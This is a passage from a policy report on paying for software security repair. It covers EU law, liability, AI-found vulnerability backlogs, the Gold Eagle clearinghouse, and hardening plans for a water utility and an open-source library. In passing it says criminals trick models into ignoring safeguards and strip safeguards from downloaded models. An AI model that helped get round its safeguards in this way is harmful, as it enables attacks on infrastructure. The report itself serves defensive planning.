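Funders can also pay to reduce the work. Node.js has cut its process for a security release from 36 steps to seven. In October, Germany's agency began paying for research into whether maintainers can fix some less dangerous flaws in public, like ordinary bugs, without the extra labor of secrecy. If they can, they will save that labor every year without another grant.

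### Legal duties that recur

A law can make companies pay for repair whether or not anyone remembers the last disaster. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are using a flaw in their product have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin, manufacturers must design products securely and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

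The act also makes clear that a company selling an application in the EU is responsible for looking after the free code inside it. Stenberg describes a large US power company that found an outdated copy of curl's code on its Windows computers and asked the curl team to upgrade it. The team couldn't, because another application had installed that copy, and only that application's maker knew how the copy had been built.

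Volunteers who publish free software without selling it are exempt, and foundations that support such software have lighter duties and face no fines. Small projects may still be burdened, because manufacturers that need evidence about their components send questionnaires to the people who wrote them. A small company that sells one program must produce much of the same paperwork as a large one. Security specialists have objected to the 24-hour rule because it creates a collection of unrepaired flaws that spies would want.

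Liability makes a software maker pay after its product causes harm. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not careless. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not the business losses that most break-ins cause. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed in 2023 that software companies should be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, but no such law had passed when it left office. It is hard to define "reasonable" for a program with thousands of unknown flaws. A vague standard could ruin a small firm, and companies soon treat a precise one as a checklist.

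Insurers ask about security at each policy renewal, usually once a year, and can punish false answers. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer, because the firm had misstated its use of a second login check, and the firm agreed to the cancellation. But insurers mostly rely on what customers tell them, and a company can avoid the conditions by dropping its policy, as the homeowners Gallagher studied did when their memories of the flood faded.

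Disclosure rules put pressure on companies through their investors and customers. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to report a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was important to investors. The rule makes incidents harder to hide, but companies judge importance for themselves, and an early report may help the attacker. It also publicizes failures much more than the repairs that prevent them, so it does little to help a manager justify a repair budget after five years without an incident.

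### Keeping attention between emergencies

Public scorecards have the best evidence, mainly from the Y2K report cards and CISA's dashboard for federal agencies. But both came with deadlines, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the scorecards caused.

curl provides a small example with no deadline at all. In August 2026 Stenberg published graphs of how fast the program ran and how much memory it used, updated every twenty minutes. Developers proposed the first improvements within hours. Two months later, one of curl's main data structures was 28 percent smaller and several functions ran about twice as fast, although no customer had demanded it. But one early change that improved its own graph made another part of the program larger. A scorecard for repairs needs at least two measures that pull against each other, such as the number of flaws closed and the number of patches withdrawn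 because they broke something.

A named owner can help, but the evidence is mixed. A strong program office rescued the Federal Aviation Administration's Y2K work, but the administrator appointed under the 2002 act did not have similar success with cybersecurity. An owner probably needs a short list of tasks and the power to move money.

Fixed meetings have little evidence of their own, since the quarterly Y2K reports came with hearings, grades and a deadline.

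Only indirect evidence supports exercises in which staff practice responding to an invented attack. A good exercise should work like a near miss that everyone recognizes as almost a disaster, the kind that made people more careful in research by Tinsley and colleagues. It also gives new employees a memory of something that happened before they arrived. Running one each year, and asking for the next year's money the same week, would be an inexpensive way to test whether this works.

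## Plan the hardening of infrastructure ahead of AI-enabled attacks

Grants, laws and scorecards can keep a repair effort going for years. In 2026 it became doubtful whether the organizations that run water, power and hospitals had that much time, because AI had made finding flaws much faster and cheaper.

More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over double the total for 2025. CyberScoop reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September, as attackers paired automated tools with cheap downloadable AI models or with illicitly resold access to other models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reports that three US agencies warned on 18 August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to study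 a type of Siemens controller. The agencies named water utilities among the sectors concerned.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers use has stayed near 1.4 percent, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks such flaws, as reported by the French site Clubic. At that rate, attackers would use 1,400 of 100,000 recorded flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total. Defenders therefore have about twice as many dangerous flaws to deal with, and have to find them among twice as many that nobody will ever use.

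### Ninety-one found, 21 reported and three patched each day

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations its most capable models so they can find and repair flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also runs its models on open-source software and reports the results to maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of this work, most recently for 2 November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, by the Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026), reproduces the totals for 22 May, when Anthropic first published them. The number of candidate flaws in May comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

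| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 18 |
| Projects with at least one report | 281 | 680 | 2 |

The backlog tripled in 164 days. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it at the same rate. To keep it from growing while the reports continue, they would have to work more than six times as fast.

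If reports arrived evenly and maintainers had the usual 90 days to patch each flaw, about 1,900 of these flaws were still within the deadline on 2 November. At most 629 of the roughly 3,200 older ones had patches, so at least 2,500 were overdue. The share of reported flaws with a patch did double over the period, from 6 to 12 percent, because patches trail reports.

Before Anthropic reports a flaw, one of six outside security firms normally reproduces it, judges its severity and writes it up. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. About 28,000 others were still unreviewed and unreported.

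Anthropic has begun to bypass the queue. In October it launched a scanner that maintainers can request if they agree to sort the results themselves. It has also sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

Faster review will not make software safer at the same pace, because maintainers still need time to write and test patches, and users need time to install them. Reports already outnumber patches by more than six to one, so extra reports mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue. By November, maintainers had not replied to about 1,450 of the 5,087 reports.

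### Why a critic counts 217 fixes

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck looked at the same project and found only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Garrity called the numbers damning.

Garrity's 217 counts only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings, while Anthropic's total of 629 includes every patch that has landed since a report went out. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger identifies a flaw and its project only after the disclosure window closes. Most of the missing 412 are probably flaws that maintainers have patched but Anthropic has not yet made public. If so, the 15 new fixes mostly show how many disclosure windows closed that autumn. Garrity's own tracking supports this, since it found 442 numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed.

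The criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Garrity found more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries in the ledger. Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals, so it must have sent more than 21 reports a day, and someone had to read the extra ones.

The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but curl confirmed a much smaller share. Daniel Stenberg's team there received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had not settled the other nine. The firms checked whether each bug was real, while the curl team judged whether it put anyone at risk. curl is also unusually well tested, so its rate probably isn't typical. If it were, about three quarters of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review would be false alarms. The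 true backlog would then be nearer 2,000 than 4,500, though maintainers would still have to read every report.

Attackers have used only two of Garrity's 442 flaws, or 0.45 percent. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because Anthropic reported them privately and maintainers could fix them before attackers learned of them. The project's purpose was to prevent attacks, and the share of flaws used could be this low either because it succeeded or because attackers had no interest in the flaws.

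The record doesn't include the most important number, how many computers have the patches. It also covers only flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source code, so nobody can use it to estimate the backlog for all software.

### A letter, an order and a clearinghouse

On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and Citigroup, published an open letter warning that they had "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, they thought organizations had only months to prepare.

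The letter asked every organization to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and to demand better security in what it buys and builds, including code written by AI. It asked security companies to test their products against current AI models and get their tools to infrastructure operators. It asked governments to share intelligence and pay for the defense of essential services, and AI developers to give defenders access to their best models during major incidents, along with money, training and practical help.

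In the letter, the companies made no commitments of their own and gave no deadlines or sums of money. Players in the laboratory games had at least pledged specific amounts, though they often broke those pledges when they didn't know how much was needed.

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, led to the three-day patching rule for federal agencies. It also directed CISA to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Under the order, AI developers may choose to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory license for AI models.

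The order also gave the Treasury and the security agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and the government can pool the flaws that AI finds. It is supposed to keep organizations from scanning the same software, remove duplicate reports, check that flaws are real, and send out patches and priorities. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle.

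Gold Eagle works inside the system that CISA already used to pass reports to software makers. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make one.

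Companies also have reasons to withhold what they know. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, says it is unclear how the government will protect firms that report a flaw before a fix exists. Y2K organizers had the same problem, and Congress eased it with a law limiting liability. A similar law from 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised companies to seek other protection, such as contract terms, in case it lapsed.

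The experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help deciding what to fix first. That is probably a fair expectation. A clearinghouse that removes duplicate reports would save maintainers a good deal of reading, but it would not provide more people to write patches.

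Since then the White House has kept announcing new efforts:

- On 29 September it unveiled another executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports.
- On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators and AI firms. CISA, which has the most experience of this work, was missing from it, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.
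- On 26 November came the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which promises a coordinated modernization of federal systems.

In early December, after a breach of a Treasury system, lawmakers questioned the heads of the bank regulators, who said they were being "vigilant" (Bracken 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). There is no sign that the breach reached Gold Eagle. But Gold Eagle is an obvious target because it collects unrepaired flaws, and companies will consider that risk before they report their own.

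The government doesn't seem to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how many owners have made repairs. During Y2K, the White House budget office could report progress to Congress as a percentage every quarter, and Koskinen was the person to blame if it stalled. The 2026 effort has no such figure, and it has several leaders rather than one.

### Is there a date?

*Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) compares the flood of flaws found by AI to the millennium bug, except that this time nobody knows which systems have the problem or "what date the new millennium starts". Two events might serve as that date.

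One possible deadline is the day an AI developer releases a stronger model to the public. The date is definite and people hear about it, but nothing happens to an unprepared water utility that day. The companies that built the most capable models of spring 2026 showed them to selected partners first and put safeguards on what they sold to everyone else. Criminals have to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or get access through somebody else, so the ability to use it for attacks spreads over weeks or months. Then another release follows, and no single release marks the last safe day.

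If the government gets a model 30 days before other partners do, it could still warn infrastructure operators that something new is coming. But the median organization in Verizon's study needed more than 30 days to fix even a flaw that attackers were already using. Operators who wait for that warning will therefore start too late on any repair that takes a month or more.

The other candidate is the day a downloadable model matches the ones that developers now restrict. This would matter more, because people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and no company can cut off a user who misbehaves. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments conclude that China either has models with these abilities already or will have them in slightly less than a year. That estimate, made after the June order, puts the latest date at about the middle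 of 2027. It covers China in general, and a Chinese company could keep its strongest model private. But the best downloadable models are Chinese and trail the leading American ones by some months, so the estimate is also a reasonable guide to when a downloadable model will have these abilities.

There is no fixed date when attackers' models will match defenders', because people would argue for weeks about whether a new model had caught up, and by then defenders would have a better one. Attackers haven't waited for a match, since the NCSC found them using cheap downloadable models in autumn 2026. AI-enabled attack is an open-ended threat that is getting worse in steps.

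A planner can still compare each job with the range of estimates, as Mosca's inequality does for encryption. Suppose the gap closes now, in six months or in twelve. Disconnecting a pump controller from the internet takes a week, so it will be done in time unless the gap has already closed. Replacing every controller in a city takes three years, which is too late in all three cases. The forecast affects only jobs that take between a few weeks and a year, such as dividing a network into separate parts, and it makes sense to do those first. The dates in a hardening plan should therefore be based on how long each job takes, and because they are imposed, somebody has to enforce them.

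### Months left, or business as usual?

The case for an emergency rests mostly on how fast attackers move. In the first half of 2026, they picked up 88 percent of newly published examples of attack code within 48 hours, according to the security company CrowdStrike. CSIS wants every organization that uses business software to strengthen its defenses within a few months, and wants Congress to pay for those that can't afford to. But the letter gave its estimate of "months" in August, and more than three months later attacks had risen with nothing close to a general collapse. Most of the security companies that signed the letter also sell AI security products.

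The NCSC drew a calmer conclusion from the same autumn's attacks. It said that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The NCSC is the more credible source because it has no product to sell. However, its conclusion covers only the attacks it had seen, and good practice is much less common than the term suggests, as Verizon's repair figures showed.

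The two sides would give a utility nearly the same list of jobs for the next six months, but they disagree about how much ordinary work it should drop to do them. The NCSC's evidence is a good reason to put basic precautions ahead of buying new AI defenses.

Given Garrity's figures, a third approach is to fix only the flaws that attackers use. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". That is mostly right for organizations that install patches, since they can't install them all, but it is riskier for the maintainers who write them. If a library has 40 unrepaired flaws, each with the usual 1.4 percent chance of being used, the chance that attackers will use at least one is 1 − 0.986⁴⁰, or 43 percent, and nobody knows in advance which one. If the maintainers wait for an attack before writing the patch, every user of the library is exposed while they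 write it.

The share may also rise, because it stayed near 1.4 percent while building an attack still took effort, and AI is reducing that effort. CISA's new rules already take this into account.

Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* argues that the companies creating the danger should face binding rules, independent oversight and accountability. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SiliconANGLE that a developer who releases stronger models while warning of disaster is "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers".

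Like the system owners who put off repairs, an AI developer bears little of the loss when somebody misuses its model, so it will probably take too little care. Rules for American developers would do more about the strongest models, which stay on the developers' own computers, than about the downloadable models that attackers already use, many of which come from abroad.

Whether to make developers pay for repairs can be decided separately from whether to license them, and it is easier to decide. At IFP's figure of $3,000 per flaw, fixing Anthropic's whole reported backlog would cost about $13 million. Dash notes that the money pledged to open-source projects by April was small compared with what investors had put into AI companies. Money can't quickly produce experienced maintainers, but it can pay for the time of those who already do the work for free.

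### A plan for a water utility

A hypothetical utility supplies 15,000 homes. It has one computer technician, a contractor who connects remotely, and Siemens controllers that run the pumps and measure out chlorine. Patching a controller means stopping part of the plant. Gallagher calls the pace of repair in such places "glacial", because operators have to negotiate each shutdown and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive.

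The utility should therefore start by making the controllers hard to reach, which staff can do while the plant keeps running.

| By | What to do | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | Take controllers and remote-access pages off the public internet; replace factory passwords | The utility, in staff time | CISA's scanning service, which looks at the utility from outside |
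| 31 January 2027 | Require a second login check for everyone who connects remotely; list the programs allowed to contact a controller and block the rest | The utility, about $20,000 | A security firm that did not do the work |
| 31 March 2027 | Run the plant by hand for a day; restore the controllers' settings from a stored copy | The utility, about $10,000 in overtime | Operators from a neighboring utility |
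| 30 June 2027 | Patch the controllers during a planned shutdown, after a trial on a spare one | The utility and a state or federal program, about $30,000 | The same outside firm |
| When the controllers wear out | Buy models that the maker will support for their whole working life | Water rates | The utility's board, before it signs the contract |

The list of permitted programs is a response to the August warning. If attackers disguise their scripts as monitoring tools, staff need to know which tools are real to recognize a fake.

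The first four steps cost $60,000, or $4 per home. Suppose they cut the yearly chance of a serious attack from 5 percent to 2 percent, and an attack would cost the town $3 million, a third of which would fall on the utility. The steps would then save the town an average of $90,000 a year, including $30,000 for the utility. The utility's share alone would cover the cost of the steps in two years.

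Replacing the controllers early would be harder to justify. It would cost $600,000 and cut the risk further, from 2 percent to 1, so the utility would need 60 years to recover the money and the town would need 20. A grant of that size would probably do more good if it paid for the first four steps at ten other utilities. These figures are invented, but any utility can put its own into the same calculation. A city where attackers could poison the water would have to count a much larger loss.

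The June order directs CISA to help utilities get tools, and in August California announced a program meant to help critical infrastructure operators find flaws and strengthen their networks. The utility should apply for whatever help exists without waiting for an answer, since the first step takes only staff time.

The checks also need consequences. A state regulator could publish the names of utilities that still have controllers on the public internet on 18 December, without identifying the machines, and an insurer could ask for the scan result when a utility renews its policy. If neither does, utilities will probably miss the date, as federal agencies missed their IPv6 targets.

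Two events should bring the later steps forward. If CISA adds a flaw in the utility's controllers to its catalog, the utility should either patch within two weeks, even if that means an unplanned shutdown, or disconnect the controller and run that part by hand. If the agencies report that attackers have moved from studying such controllers to taking them over, the utility should hold the March exercise that week.

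### A plan for an open-source library

Suppose thousands of programs, possibly including one on the water utility's office computers, use a C++ library that reads image files. Two volunteers maintain the library and have ten hours a week between them. On 7 December 2026, an AI company sends them 40 reports, each with the usual 90-day deadline, which falls on 7 March 2027.

By then the volunteers will have about 130 hours. Suppose reading a report takes an hour and fixing a real flaw takes six. If the proportion of false alarms is the same as curl's, about ten of the 40 reports are real, and the work takes 40 + 10 × 6 = 100 hours, so the volunteers can meet the deadline. If it is the same as the outside firms', 38 are real, the work takes 40 + 38 × 6 = 268 hours, and they would miss the deadline by more than three months. They can't tell which case they are in until they have read the reports.

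| By | What to do | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2026 | Publish rules for reports: each must include a file that triggers the flaw and, if possible, a tested patch; give an address for emergencies | Nobody; it takes an evening | Anyone can read the rules |
| 18 January 2027 | Read all 40 reports and sort them; switch on the length checks in the C++ library tools | The volunteers' time | The company that sent the reports answers questions about them |
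| 7 March 2027 | Fix every flaw that a stranger's image file could trigger, then as many others as time allows | The company that sent the reports, up to about $21,000 | The second volunteer, plus one large user that tests each release on real images |
| 31 December 2027 | Replace the code that opens files with a version in a memory-safe language | A public fund or industry grant | An outside reviewer, included in the grant |

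The $21,000 is the cost of the missing 138 hours at $150 each. The sender should pay because it chose how many reports to send. If the bill grows with the number of real flaws it wants repaired in 90 days, the sender also has a reason to send the worst ones first. Nothing obliges an AI company to accept this, but the volunteers have some bargaining power because they can refuse unchecked reports in bulk until somebody pays to sort them.

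The maintainers of an image library should judge a flaw mainly by whether a stranger's file can trigger it, because users routinely open such files. A flaw that only a logged-in attacker can exploit, like the one in the invented stock program, can wait.

Every program that includes the library also has to ship the new version. The volunteers can't make that happen, but they can limit the March release to the repairs so that other developers have little reason to postpone it. A large company that uses the library could pay for the testing, which would protect its own customers.

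The volunteers should publish each month how many reports are still open after 90 days and how many patches they had to withdraw. If the first number is still above ten in April, they should stop taking ordinary reports for a month and keep the emergency address open, as the OpenJS group did in September.
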